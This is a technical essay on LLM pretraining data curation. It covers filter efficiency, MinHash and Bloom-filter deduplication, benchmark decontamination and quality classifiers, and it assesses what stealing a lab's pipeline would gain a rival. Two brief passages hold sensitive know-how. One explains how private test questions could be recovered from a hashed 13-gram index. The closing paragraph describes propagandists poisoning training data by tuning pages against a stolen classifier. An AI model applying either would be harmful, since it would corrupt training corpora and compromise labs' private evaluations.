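To compare possible rules, Reflection first has a judge model score a few thousand random documents from each subject from 0 to 4. It then calculates each rule's filter efficiency:

e(F) = (q_keep − q_all) / r

Here q_all is the average score of the whole pool, q_keep is the average score of what remains after filter F, and r is the share of tokens that F removes. Both averages weight each document by its number of tokens. Removing documents at random has an expected efficiency of zero.

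Suppose a pool has an average score of 1.5. One rule removes 10 percent of the tokens and raises the average to 1.6, so its efficiency is 0.1/0.1 = 1. Another removes 30 percent and raises the average to 1.7, so its efficiency is 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.67. The second rule improves the corpus more overall, but less per token removed.

With a little algebra, the formula reduces to the average score of the kept text minus the average score of the removed text. In the first case the removed text must have averaged 0.6, and 1.6 − 0.6 is again 1. This exposes a weakness: a rule that removes a handful of terrible pages gets an excellent efficiency and makes almost no difference to the corpus. Picking the top-ranked rule every time would therefore be a mistake, and Reflection leaves room for judgment:

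1. Start with basic limits on document length and average word length.
2. List every rule with one or two conditions, trying a range of cutoffs for each signal, and calculate the efficiency of each on the documents that are left.
3. Read what the leading rules would remove and keep. Choose one, which need not be the top-ranked rule, and adjust its cutoff if necessary.
4. Apply it, and repeat from step 2 until no remaining rule is worth the text it would cost.

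The search takes little computing. Forty signals with ten cutoffs each, in either direction, would give 800 single conditions and about 320,000 pairs, which an ordinary computer could check against a few thousand documents fairly quickly. Penedo and colleagues had to train models to test each of their 16 candidates. But Reflection's shortcut depends entirely on the judge. If the prompt causes the judge to underrate some kind of useful page, the search will remove those pages.

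### What a thief could replace with public tools

For ordinary web pages, a stolen extractor would add little, since several free ones do about equally well. The filtering rules are nearly as easy to replace. Reflection has published the search method and the list of signals, so a small team with an open judge model could probably find decent rules of its own within weeks. Stolen rules would save that time, but they may not work well without the extractor they were tuned on. An extractor that preserves tables and code produces more short lines and fewer lines that end in punctuation, so a cutoff tuned on its output would be wrong for text from trafilatura.

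A parser for technical pages is worth more. MinerU-HTML is public and may be as good as Reflection's, but nobody has published a comparison. The difference between good and average extraction seems to be about a point on general benchmarks, but it could be much larger for a model that reads tables and writes code. A thief would also get the fixes for the odd pages the lab's engineers had come across.

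Stealing the PDF system would probably save a rival the most work. Its main components are public, including the vLLM software that runs the transcription model, and Reflection describes the detectors in unusual detail. But without the stolen code, a rival would have to write and debug everything that connects these components, and would discover many of the strange failures only by running the system on a huge number of files. A rival that stole the code would still have to retune the system for its own chips, and would still need the PDFs.

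## Removing duplicates and test questions

Web crawls contain many copies of the same text. Newspapers reprint the same agency stories, mirrors copy whole websites, and Common Crawl collects many of the same pages in successive snapshots. Training on all the copies wastes compute and makes a model more likely to memorize the repeated text. Even after Reflection removed exact copies, near-duplicates made up about half of Beam's remaining web text.

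Pipelines also remove training documents that contain questions from the tests a lab uses to judge its models. These documents are much rarer than duplicates. Removing them, which is called decontamination, uses similar tools, but its main purpose is to prevent inflated test scores.

### Exact and near copies

Exact copies are easy to find, because identical texts have identical hashes. In *CuraWeb*, a corpus built from twelve years of Common Crawl snapshots, removing them cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. The hashes need little storage. Reflection used MD5 hashes, which are 16 bytes each, so those for all 245 billion of its pages would fit in about 4 terabytes. But changing a single character changes the hash, so two copies of an article with different dates at the top would both stay in the corpus.

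Pipelines usually find near copies by comparing documents' n-grams, which are overlapping sequences of n words or tokens. The similarity s of two documents is the number of distinct n-grams they share, divided by the number of distinct n-grams that appear in either. Calculating s for every pair is impractical, since Reflection's 97 billion remaining documents would make almost 5 × 10^21 pairs.

MinHash is a way of estimating similarity from short signatures, and locality-sensitive hashing uses the signatures to find likely matches without comparing every pair. Penedo and colleagues combined them as follows for FineWeb:

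1. Split each document into 5-grams of words. "Boil the eggs for nine minutes" has two, one starting with "boil" and one with "the".
2. Run every 5-gram through 112 different hash functions, each of which turns it into a number. For each function, keep only the smallest number. These 112 numbers are the document's signature.
3. Divide the signature into 14 buckets of 8 numbers.
4. Treat two documents as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket. A computer can find these matches by sorting.
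5. Join the matches into clusters. If A matches B and B matches C, all three belong together, even if A and C do not match. Keep one document from each cluster, chosen at random.

Each hash function in effect puts the 5-grams of both documents in a random order. The two smallest numbers agree if the 5-gram that comes first is one that the documents share, and the chance of that is s. All 8 numbers in a bucket therefore agree with probability s^8, and the chance of a match in at least one of the 14 buckets is:

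P = 1 − (1 − s^8)^14

For s = 0.75, s^8 is about 0.10, so the chance that a given bucket fails to match is about 90 percent. The chance that all 14 fail is about 23 percent, so the chance that at least one matches is about 77 percent.

RefinedWeb, an earlier open corpus that also came from Common Crawl, used 9,000 hash functions in 450 buckets of 20. The same reasoning gives its chances of a match:

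| Similarity | FineWeb, 112 hashes | RefinedWeb, 9,000 hashes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.80 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | almost 100% |

The cutoff falls at about the same similarity in both settings, but it is much sharper in RefinedWeb's. Penedo and colleagues decided that the sharper cutoff did not justify computing 80 times as many hashes.

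Good settings also depend on the extractor. If it leaves the same 700-word menu on every 300-word article of a website, about 70 percent of each page's 5-grams come from the menu. The chance that a page has at least one bucket filled entirely from the menu is then 1 − (1 − 0.7^8)^14, or 56 percent. Pages with the same menu-filled bucket match one another even if their articles differ, and the pipeline keeps only one page from each cluster, so it could lose around half of the site's articles. A thief who ran a lab's deduplication settings on text from a worse extractor might not notice such losses for some time.

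### Why FineWeb kept more duplicates

The most important choice for FineWeb was which documents to compare with each other. After basic filtering, Penedo and colleagues had about 36 trillion tokens from 96 snapshots. They first removed duplicates across the whole collection, working from the newest snapshot to the oldest. This removed as much as 90 percent of the text in the oldest snapshots, because so many of their pages had already appeared in newer ones. In all, 4 trillion tokens remained.

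Models trained on 350 billion of these tokens did only slightly better than models trained with no deduplication at this stage, and far worse than models trained on RefinedWeb. To find out why, the team examined a snapshot from late 2013, in which deduplication had kept 31 billion tokens and removed 460 billion. (Penedo and colleagues describe the split as 10 percent kept and 90 percent removed, but these counts imply about 6 and 94.) They trained one model on the kept text and another on the removed text, which they first deduplicated on its own, leaving 171 billion tokens. The model trained on the removed text was better. When the team read samples, they found that the kept text had more advertising, more meaningless lists of keywords and worse formatting than the removed text.

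This probably happened because good pages tend to stay online. The process deleted the 2013 copy of a useful article because later snapshots also contained it, but kept a spam page that disappeared within months because it had no later copy. Repeated over dozens of old snapshots, this left many short-lived pages in the corpus.

Penedo and colleagues then removed duplicates within each snapshot separately. This left 20 trillion tokens, and models trained on them performed as well as models trained on RefinedWeb. They suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from shrinking clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing the last few copies of an ordinary page can do harm.

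They also tried four lighter ways of removing duplicates across snapshots, starting from the 20 trillion tokens. Keeping one document per web address left 5.6 trillion. The other three methods, which removed repeated lines, left between 2.9 and 4.4 trillion. All four produced worse models than the 20 trillion tokens did.

These experiments took a lot of compute because small tests can't detect most duplicates. If a corpus consisted of 100 identical snapshots of 200 billion tokens each, a sample of 28 billion tokens, the size FineWeb used to test filters, would include each distinct document 0.14 times on average. Most of the sampled documents would appear only once, so the corpus would seem to have almost no duplicates. At 350 billion tokens, the average rises to 1.75. Judging by the chip-hours that Li and colleagues report for their runs, training one of FineWeb's test models on 350 billion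 tokens would take roughly 2,300 H100 hours. If the team trained the usual two models for each of the seven versions (no deduplication, all snapshots together, each snapshot alone and the four lighter methods), the total would be about 33,000 hours, or two fifths of the compute for all of FineWeb's ablations.

The result of this work is a single choice between deduplicating each snapshot separately and deduplicating all of them together. An employee could pass it on in one sentence, and a rival could apply it in minutes. It would have been well worth stealing while it was secret, but Penedo and colleagues published it with their code in 2024, and anyone can now use it.

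A thief could also easily copy this choice into the wrong pipeline. Reflection and the pipeline behind the open model Olmo 3 both remove duplicates across their entire mixtures, then sort their web text by quality and deliberately repeat the better documents. FineWeb tested deduplication before any such step, so long-lived pages could count for more only if their extra copies stayed in. With an accurate quality classifier, a lab can probably remove the copies, discard the remaining junk, and choose what to repeat.

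### Other methods of deduplication

DCLM-Baseline used a Bloom filter, which records which items have been processed without storing their text. The filter is a long row of bits, all initially set to 0. For each item, several hash functions pick positions in the row. If any of those bits is 0, the item is new, and the program sets them all to 1. If they are all 1, the item is probably a repeat. The filter flags every repeat, but it also flags some new items, more often as the row fills up. To catch near copies, a program can check short sequences of words and drop a passage when most of its sequences are already in the filter.

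Li and colleagues compared their modified Bloom filter with a pipeline built around MinHash, using 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 276 billion tokens. The models' CORE scores were within 0.2 points of each other. The researchers chose the Bloom filter for the final corpus because it was easier to run on more than 10 terabytes of text.

Reflection uses MinHash only to find candidate pairs of duplicates. It then calculates the edit distance between the documents in each pair, which is the number of tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, adjusted for length. This removes many of the false matches that MinHash produces near its cutoff. Reflection sometimes skips this check for very long documents and highly repetitive clusters, accepting some mistakes to save computing and time.

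When two documents match, Reflection keeps the one that ranks higher on a list of preferred sources and on document quality, whereas FineWeb picks at random. The difference could matter if one copy comes from a clean archive and the other from a site that scraped it. Reflection does not publish its source list or its similarity cutoff.

Olmo 3's pipeline also removes repeated passages inside documents that are otherwise different. Exact hashing first cut its web pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion. MinHash, followed by a direct comparison of the documents in each cluster, reduced this to 9.8 billion. The pipeline then used a suffix array to search for strings of at least 500 bytes that occurred more than once. A suffix array is an index that sorts every position in the text by what follows it, which puts repeated strings next to each other. Removing the extra occurrences, mostly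 standard headers and footers, cut another 14 percent of the text.

None of these methods reliably finds pages that repeat the same content in different words or with different numbers. *CuraWeb* gives the example of salary calculators with a separate page for each American state. Some of these clusters contain hundreds of thousands of pages. One solution is to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and remove documents whose embeddings are very close. Li and colleagues tried this on about 100 million documents and discarded a quarter of them, but the CORE score fell slightly, from 27.5 to 27.1.

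Technical pages on the same subject can be mistaken for duplicates because their shared vocabulary gives them similar embeddings. *CuraWeb* therefore gives a document penalty points for each close match and removes it only when its total reaches 10. Even an almost perfect match adds only 8 points, so a single match is never enough. For the closest matches, this lowered the false-positive rate from 37.5 to 28 percent, which is still high.

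### Finding test questions

Test questions enter a corpus in several ways. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, lists web pages that quote the questions, synthetic data made from benchmark problems, and public datasets that include the test sets.

Reflection removes a training document if it contains at least 30 percent of the distinct 13-grams (runs of 13 consecutive tokens) in any one test item. For example, a 112-token question has 100 13-grams, so Reflection would remove a page that copied 42 consecutive tokens of it, which contain 30. If the page were 50,000 tokens long, the copied part would be less than a tenth of a percent of its text, and a test based on the share of the page would miss it.

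Other teams use different criteria for a match. *K2-Horizon*'s developers looked for any matching 8-gram from 208 benchmarks, then removed matches for the 18 on which they report results. The pipeline in *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which uses Nvidia's public NeMo Curator software, checks for matching n-grams of 8 to 13. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that these differences make contamination rates hard to compare across studies.

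The rates of overlap between training data and test questions are generally very low. Gowtham and colleagues searched 62 million documents with a public tool developed for Olmo 3 and found 243 that overlapped with their benchmarks. The worst dataset in *K2-Horizon*, a collection of reasoning examples for a later stage of training, had matches in 0.026 percent of its documents.

Removing overlaps between training data and tests often makes little difference to scores. Li and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for pages that contained an MMLU question and at least one of its answer options, and deleted the matching text. A model trained on the cleaned corpus scored 52.7 on MMLU, compared with 51.8 for one trained on the original. A similar deletion for HellaSwag raised the score on that test from 77.9 to 78.4. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) describes removing overlaps from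 both the training data and the tests. Dropping 163 test items that overlapped with FineWeb-Edu hardly changed the measured gain from a new data filter, which went from 2.05 to 2.10 points in one comparison and from 2.86 to 2.88 in another.

But contamination can matter more when it comes late in training. Olmo 3's developers trained two models on 100 billion tokens of late-stage data, one with the leaked benchmark text and one without. Removing the leaked text substantially lowered scores on some benchmarks, including the reading comprehension tests DROP and SQuAD. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked in full, the model trained on clean data scored higher, perhaps because the leaked problems were in a different format from the test.

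### Questions in other words

Replacing every thirteenth token in a question changes all of its 13-grams, and so does translating the question. *K2-Horizon* states that its search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) carried out the most thorough search for such items in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They embedded 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining data and all of its later training data, selected the texts closest to each benchmark question, and asked a language model whether solving the training item would be enough to solve the test item. They found at least one such "semantic duplicate" for 76 percent of the problems in a CodeForces programming benchmark and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises.

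Standard methods removed few of these duplicates. The best single method caught 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates. All the methods together caught 11 percent of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6 percent of the MBPP duplicates. The search also found exact copies of about half of the test set for ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in data for a late stage of Olmo 3's training. The developers have since fixed this, but it shows that even careful teams with good tools can miss exact copies.

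To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned three models (gave them further training on a small dataset) with and without rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as stories. The rewritten questions raised scores on the other half by 10 to 11 points. The experiment was meant to use a realistic frequency of duplicates, but the frequency came from MBPP because the search had found no duplicates of MuSR. The models also trained ten times on a set of only 10,000 examples. An equally rare duplicate in a pretraining corpus of trillions of tokens would probably have a smaller effect.

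It's also debatable whether all of this counts as contamination. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain many such functions. A model that learns to write one from that code has learned some programming. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises also raised scores on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55 to 67 percent, which suggests that part of the gain was real. For MuSR, scores on a related benchmark did not improve, though that benchmark was so hard for Olmo 3 that the model was close to guessing.

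Some labs now search for paraphrased test questions, but mostly in later training data, where there is much less text. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a system that shortlists suspicious samples with embeddings and passes them to a judge model. The system removed 0.09 percent of the samples, but these matched 6 percent of the benchmark questions. Reflection uses a similar combination on its competitive programming data.

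Doing the same for a whole pretraining corpus would take a lot of compute. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight H100 chips to embed 260 gigabytes of text. At that rate, embedding FineWeb's 44 terabytes would take about 65,000 chip-hours, not much less than all of FineWeb's ablations took together.

### What stolen code would add

Most deduplication code has good public equivalents, but stealing a lab's version would save a rival some of the work of making it run reliably on thousands of machines. The list of preferred sources might be more interesting because it would show which suppliers and websites the lab trusts most. A thief without access to the same sources could use only part of it.

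Decontamination code would do little to make a thief's models more capable, but it would help the thief measure them accurately. As *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* notes, developers use benchmarks to decide which version of a model to keep, so contaminated scores can lead them to choose a worse one. A thief could get most of this benefit from public tools, at least for public benchmarks.

Reflection removes text that overlaps with its private validation sets of code and web pages, so its decontamination system must hold either those sets or an index made from them. A thief would learn what the lab measures and get tests that its engineers had found useful for comparing recipes.

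Storing the index as hashes would not fully protect the tests. Someone with the code can hash any text and check whether it is in the index. Because the 13-grams overlap, a thief who guessed one, perhaps from a standard opening phrase, would already know the first 12 tokens of the next. Finding the last token would take at most about 152,000 tries, the size of Beam's vocabulary, and the thief could repeat this to the end of the question. A lab that discovered such a theft would have to replace its private tests, since the questions could end up on the web and then in its next crawl.

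## Quality classifiers and the labels they learn from

Rules and deduplication leave behind many pages that are fluent, unique and nearly useless, such as thin articles written to attract search traffic. A large language model could pick out most of them, but running one on billions of documents would cost too much, so developers use quality classifiers instead. Making and applying one takes four steps:

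1. Collect labeled examples. One way is to choose a set of documents to stand for good text and use random web pages as the bad examples. Another is to have a judge model grade a sample of web pages.
2. Train a small model to predict the label or grade from the text.
3. Score every document in the corpus.
4. Set a threshold and discard the documents below it, or sort the documents into tiers and repeat the best ones more often.

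The third step limits the size of the classifier. Gowtham and colleagues timed two kinds of classifier on 100 billion tokens. A fastText classifier took 30 minutes, and a neural network with 110 million parameters took 21.5 hours. At those speeds, fastText would take about three days to score the 14.9 trillion tokens of ordinary English that Beam's rules left, and the neural network would take over four months.

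FastText is free software that classifies text in a very simple way. It stores a vector, a list of perhaps 100 numbers, for every word and usually for every pair of neighboring words. To score a document, it looks up the vectors for the document's words and pairs, averages them into a single vector v, and calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·v))

Here w is another vector learned in training, and w·v is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. p is the estimated probability that the document belongs with the good examples. Training adjusts w and the word vectors to raise p for good examples and lower it for bad ones. Averaging discards word order, except within pairs, so fastText's score depends only on vocabulary and short phrases and can't measure whether an argument is sound or a fact is correct.

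### Which examples to learn from

In 2024, Li and colleagues compared seven ways of filtering the same web text. They trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on the results and measured CORE, their average over 22 tasks:

| Filter | How it chooses documents | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| fastText | Similarity to chosen good examples | 30.2 |
| Top-k logits | A small language model's confidence that each word is among k reasonable choices | 29.2 |
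| Perplexity | How well a small language model predicts the text | 29.0 |
| AskLLM | A language model's answer when asked if the document is helpful | 28.6 |
| None | – | 27.5 |
| Embedding classifier | Similarity to good examples, using embeddings | 27.2 |
| Semantic deduplication | Removal of documents with similar meanings | 27.1 |
| PageRank | How likely other pages are to link to the document | 26.1 |

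The simplest classifier performed best, and three of the filters did worse than no filter. Some of the ranking could be due to chance, since Li and colleagues did not have the compute to study variation between runs properly.

The perplexity and top-k filters use a language model to score data, so they need no labels. The scoring model in this case had 154 million parameters and was trained on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers. The method based on neuron activations also needs a model's weights, but it uses the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. A thief could easily copy a scoring model of 154 million parameters along with the code. If a lab scored pages with one of its large models, the code would be of little use without that model.

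Li and colleagues then kept fastText and changed only the good examples. They trained each classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random web pages, and kept the top 10 percent of the corpus. The resulting 6.9-billion-parameter models scored as follows:

| Good examples | CORE |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 |
| A mix like the one used for GPT-3 (Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit) | 37.5 |
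| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

OpenHermes 2.5 is a collection of synthetic instructions and answers, and ExplainLikeImFive is a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. Choosing these over the GPT-3 mix added 3.5 points. For comparison, training a similar model on twice as many tokens of DCLM-Baseline added 4.8 points. Most people would probably say Wikipedia is better written than a forum, so this result fits the finding that human judgments of quality were of limited value.

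A lab could record a discovery like this in one line of a settings file and keep it secret. Li and colleagues published theirs, and at least three other teams have since used their classifier.

### Having a model grade the examples

Penedo and colleagues took the other approach for FineWeb-Edu. They asked Llama 3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to grade 460,000 pages from a 2024 snapshot for their value in teaching. Their prompt builds the grade one point at a time:

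- The first point is for some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements.
- The second is for a page that deals with such a topic but is superficial or disorganized.
- The third is for a coherent page that introduces ideas from a school curriculum.
- The fourth is for something like a textbook chapter, with little irrelevant material and nothing too advanced for young pupils.
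- The fifth is for a page that is outstanding for teaching at that level.

The judge has to justify its total in up to 100 words before stating it. Penedo and colleagues found that adding up points worked better than asking for a single rating. They specified school-level knowledge to keep the judge from favoring highly technical pages, such as abstracts of scientific papers.

They then trained a classifier on 410,000 of the grades and tested it on the other 50,000. It consists of a public embedding model, which they left almost unchanged, and a linear regression that turns each embedding into a score. Most of the 438-megabyte file is therefore public. The team kept pages with a rounded score of 3 or more because that gave the best balance between tests of knowledge and other tests, such as HellaSwag. On the held-out pages, the classifier's keep-or-discard decisions had an F1 score of 82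 percent. (F1 combines the share of selected pages that are good with the share of good pages selected.)

Penedo and colleagues compared FineWeb-Edu with the unfiltered FineWeb by training 1.71-billion-parameter models on 350 billion tokens. FineWeb-Edu produced large gains, raising the MMLU score from 33 to 37 percent and the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 percent. But the judge rated pages on their value as school-level teaching material, so this filter was especially likely to improve ARC scores.

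The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was worse at predicting ordinary web text. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 14.5 to 18.3 on a sample from Common Crawl and from 247 to 575 on a set of tweets in African American English. It fell from 32 to 23 on scientific papers and fell slightly on code. The filter also raised the share of pages about education and history and lowered the share about business, entertainment and travel.

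### Combining classifiers

DCLM's and FineWeb-Edu's classifiers choose mostly different pages. Su, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Nemotron-CC*, ran both on a 2021 snapshot. At least one classifier rated 11.4 million documents highly, but both did so for only 10 percent of them.

This suggested that each classifier was missing a lot of good text, so the Nvidia team combined three:

1. They had two other judge models, Mixtral 8x22B and Nemotron-4 340B, grade the same 460,000 pages that Penedo and colleagues had used. They trained one classifier on each set of grades and added DCLM's as the third.
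2. They ranked all documents by each classifier's score and divided each ranking into 20 equal buckets, numbered from 0 to 19.
3. They gave each document the highest of its three bucket numbers, so one enthusiastic classifier was enough.
4. To find out what the buckets were worth, they took a partly trained 8-billion-parameter model and continued its training for 50 billion tokens, with 34 percent of the text coming from the bucket under test. They used the benchmark results to group the buckets into five quality levels.

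The team then trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each, using the pages that each method rated highly:

| Classifier | Share of text rated high | Average of nine tasks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 59.0 | 55.4 |
| DCLM | 11% | 58.4 | 56.0 |
| Mixtral's grades | 9% | 58.1 | 53.2 |
| Nemotron's grades | 14% | 58.0 | 54.9 |
| Three combined | 25% | 59.4 | 56.4 |

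The combination barely raised the scores, but it yielded about two to three times as much text of similar value. The extra text matters more to a lab with a very long training run than another point on a benchmark.

Other teams have paired DCLM's classifier with one of their own. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes a second fastText model trained on synthetic text and on pages that a language model had rated as educational. Gowtham and colleagues took the training questions from nine benchmarks and used the web pages with the most similar embeddings as good examples for their classifier. Keeping pages that either classifier accepted raised a 530-million-parameter model's average score from 45.5 to 48.2. That average covers the same nine benchmarks, so the gain on other tasks could well be smaller.

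### What a high score means

In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested the usual explanation for why these classifiers work, which is that they find web pages resembling the good examples. They trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top-scoring shares of a web corpus. As the filter became stricter, accuracy on ARC's easier questions generally rose, but loss on the good examples usually fell at first and then rose. For two of the sets of good examples, a model trained on strictly filtered text predicted the examples worse than one trained on unfiltered text.

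The reason lies in what the classifier learns. If it had perfect information, its score for a document would be

s = g / (g + w)

where g is how common that kind of document is among the good examples and w is how common it is on the web. Suppose that news reports make up 10 percent of the good examples and 5 percent of the web, while worked physics problems make up 1 percent of the good examples and 0.1 percent of the web. The news reports score 10/15, or 0.67, and the physics problems score 1/1.1, or 0.91. A strict filter would keep the physics and discard the news, even though news is ten times as common among the good examples. A model trained on what is left would then be bad at predicting news, which would raise its average loss on the good examples.

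Nait Saada and colleagues found this pattern when they divided one set of good examples into tenths by score. As filtering became stricter, the loss on the top tenth kept falling, while the loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. The top tenth was also the most similar to the benchmark, which explains how benchmark scores could improve while the average loss rose.

Nait Saada and colleagues also found that training a model on filtered text could work better than training it on an unlimited supply of good examples. They used one classifier to select the top 20 percent of the web corpus, then trained a second classifier using that selection as its good examples. A model trained on the top 1 percent of the second classifier's ranking reached 53.8 percent accuracy, compared with 50.1 percent for one trained directly on the selection. They conclude that quality filtering is useful mainly for removing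 bad text at scale, and that small sets of excellent text are usually more valuable for training classifiers than for training language models.

Filtering too strictly can also make a model worse. In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Gao (2021) varied how much text a simple classifier discarded while keeping the amount of training text constant. As the classifier discarded more, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. Gao attributes the decline to very strict filtering favoring pages that share superficial features with the good examples but are not as good.

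Style is one such feature. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia without changing the information. The average score from FineWeb-Edu's classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and scores from the two Nvidia classifiers rose by more. With a threshold of 3, between 5 and 7 percent of the pages passed only after rewriting. The judge model probably caused some of this. Human raters who followed the same grading instructions scored 100 of the pages an average of 0.77 points lower than the judge did, but the researchers had picked pages on which rewriting changed the score the most, so the gap on ordinary pages may be smaller.

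Another weakness of DCLM's approach is that many of the random web pages it uses as bad examples are good. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) tested a classifier trained in the same way and found that many of the pages the classifier rated as certain to be good were plainly noise or nonsense. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of French and English models, found that DCLM's classifier ranks text resembling benchmark questions especially highly. If a pipeline keeps a tenth of its text, including every leaked question, those questions become ten times as common in the corpus. Some of the classifier's benchmark gains could come from this, although removing MMLU questions from DCLM-Baseline did not lower the score on that test.

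### How much better a private classifier can be

Beam's classifier offers the best public measurement of the gap between a company's private classifier and the open ones. Reflection needed a classifier that could rank documents across the whole range of quality, because it planned to repeat each tier a different number of times. It made one as follows:

1. Engineers wrote a prompt that asks a strong language model whether to keep or discard a page. They checked the answers against a small set of tricky pages that they had picked by hand, including well-written pages on taboo subjects. The final judge's agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.82, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.
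2. They chose several hundred thousand documents from a pool of 522 million. The best selection method roughly kept the natural mix of the web but added more documents in rare formats, and more that an older internal classifier had rated as middling or good.
3. The judge labeled these documents, and Reflection trained two classifiers on the labels, one with fastText and one with a small model of its own design.

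Reflection compared both with the open classifiers in three ways:

| Test | DCLM (fastText) | FineWeb-Edu | Reflection (fastText) | Reflection (in-house) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the judge on ordinary web pages (Keep-AUC) | 0.595 | 0.664 | 0.850 | 0.949 |
| Agreement with human labels on the tricky pages (AUC) | 0.648 | 0.517 | 0.746 | 0.913 |
| Agreement with a ranking of about 100 pages (Spearman) | 0.017 | 0.371 | 0.687 | 0.878 |

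AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random good page above a random bad one, so guessing would get 0.5. The Spearman correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

The first row exaggerates Reflection's lead because it measures agreement with the judge that labeled the training data for Reflection's classifiers. The other two classifiers learned from different definitions of quality. The ranking in the third row also came from one of Reflection's judge models, which compared pages in pairs. Only the second row uses human labels, and Reflection had seen those pages during part of its judge's tuning.

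The difference between the two fastText columns is a rough measure of how much the labels contributed. On ordinary web pages, changing the training examples raised the AUC by 0.26, and replacing fastText with the in-house model added another 0.10. On the tricky pages, the new examples added 0.10 and the in-house model added 0.17. A thief who took only the labels could therefore train a fairly good classifier with free software, but it would make more mistakes on the tricky pages.

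The compute efficiency of 1.35 relative to DCLM's classifier is stronger evidence, because it comes from training language models and doesn't depend on the judge's assessments. Reflection sorted the same English web text into tiers with each classifier and repeated the tiers on the same schedule, so only the ranking differed.

Even so, a rival that used public tools might lose less than this. Li and colleagues designed DCLM's classifier to find the top tenth of a corpus, but Reflection's test also depended on how well it ranked the tiers below that. The test also measured the loss on general web text, which puts a classifier that favors a narrow range of pages at a disadvantage, as FineWeb-Edu's perplexity figures show. The published comparison does not include Nvidia's combination of three classifiers, which would probably have been harder to beat.

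### Stealing a classifier or making a new one

A good classifier seems to be the most valuable small file in a pipeline. The prompt, labels and weights would take seconds to copy, and the weights work without the judge model that produced the labels. The weights are also easy to use in another pipeline. Nvidia, the GneissWeb team, and Gowtham and colleagues all applied DCLM's classifier to web text they had processed in their own ways. Gowtham and colleagues had to raise its threshold from about 0.018 to 0.025 when they paired it with a second classifier, but a thief could make a similar adjustment with a few small training runs.

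If the full gain of 1.35 carried over to a training run the size of Beam's, the thief would need only 4 million chip-hours to train a model that would otherwise take 5.4 million. The actual saving would be smaller, since English web text made up only 35 percent of Beam's training tokens.

However, anyone with access to a strong model can make new labels. If each page and its prompt came to 2,000 tokens, grading 460,000 pages would take 920 million tokens and cost less than $3,000 at an assumed price of $3 per million tokens. Training the classifier is also cheap, so a team with the budget to pretrain a large model can afford to try dozens of prompts.

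Nvidia's experiment is the best evidence that such relabeling works. Su and colleagues replaced the judge behind FineWeb-Edu with two others, and the average score fell by about a point, from 59.0 to 58.1 and 58.0. Even that drop may be misleading because of one test, Social IQA, a three-choice test of social common sense. The models trained with DCLM's classifier and with Nemotron's grades scored about 34 on it, close to chance, while the other three scored about 46. Without that test, the average is 61.0 for Nemotron's grades and 60.6 for FineWeb-Edu's.

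Teams working in other languages have also rebuilt the method. *From Data to Device* (2026) did so for German, with a new judge and new labels, and the model trained on pages its filters rejected did worst. In *Curió-Edu 7B*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) continued training a 7-billion-parameter model on 10 billion Portuguese tokens that classifiers had rated as educational or scientific. After two passes it scored 37.6, compared with 34.6 for a model trained on 100 billion unfiltered tokens. With 1.1-billion-parameter models, the unfiltered text gave slightly better results. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) found that a multilingual classifier trained on only some of the languages it had to filter could do almost as well as possible.

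Rebuilding a classifier can also fail in ways that are easy to miss. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) describes two Arabic classifiers that had high accuracy on one test set but did not correctly identify any of its good documents. A classifier that rejects everything can still be highly accurate if nearly all the documents are bad. A thief with a proven classifier would avoid mistakes like this and know from the start that the classifier had improved a large model.

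A frontier lab could gain a more lasting advantage from having a stronger judge. If its best models are better than any a rival can use, a classifier trained on their labels would pick up some of their ability to judge quality. Nvidia's results show little sign of this, since two quite different judges led to similar scores. But Nvidia trained the same small embedding model on both sets of labels, and that model may have been unable to learn the finer distinctions.

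A stolen classifier also applies its makers' definition of quality. FineWeb-Edu's classifier would be a poor choice for a company that wanted its model to understand business documents or informal speech, and changing the threshold would not fix that. A thief who had the prompt could change the definition and relabel pages. For a team that expects to keep improving its data, the prompt and the hand-picked test pages might be more valuable than the weights, because they record the mistakes the lab's engineers learned to look for.

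The weights could still be useful to someone who doesn't train models. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz warn that malicious actors could get their own material into training data by exploiting the kinds of text a classifier scores highly. A propagandist with a private copy could rewrite pages and check their scores repeatedly before publishing them, then wait for the lab's next crawl. The lab could respond by training a new classifier, but only if it knew about the theft.

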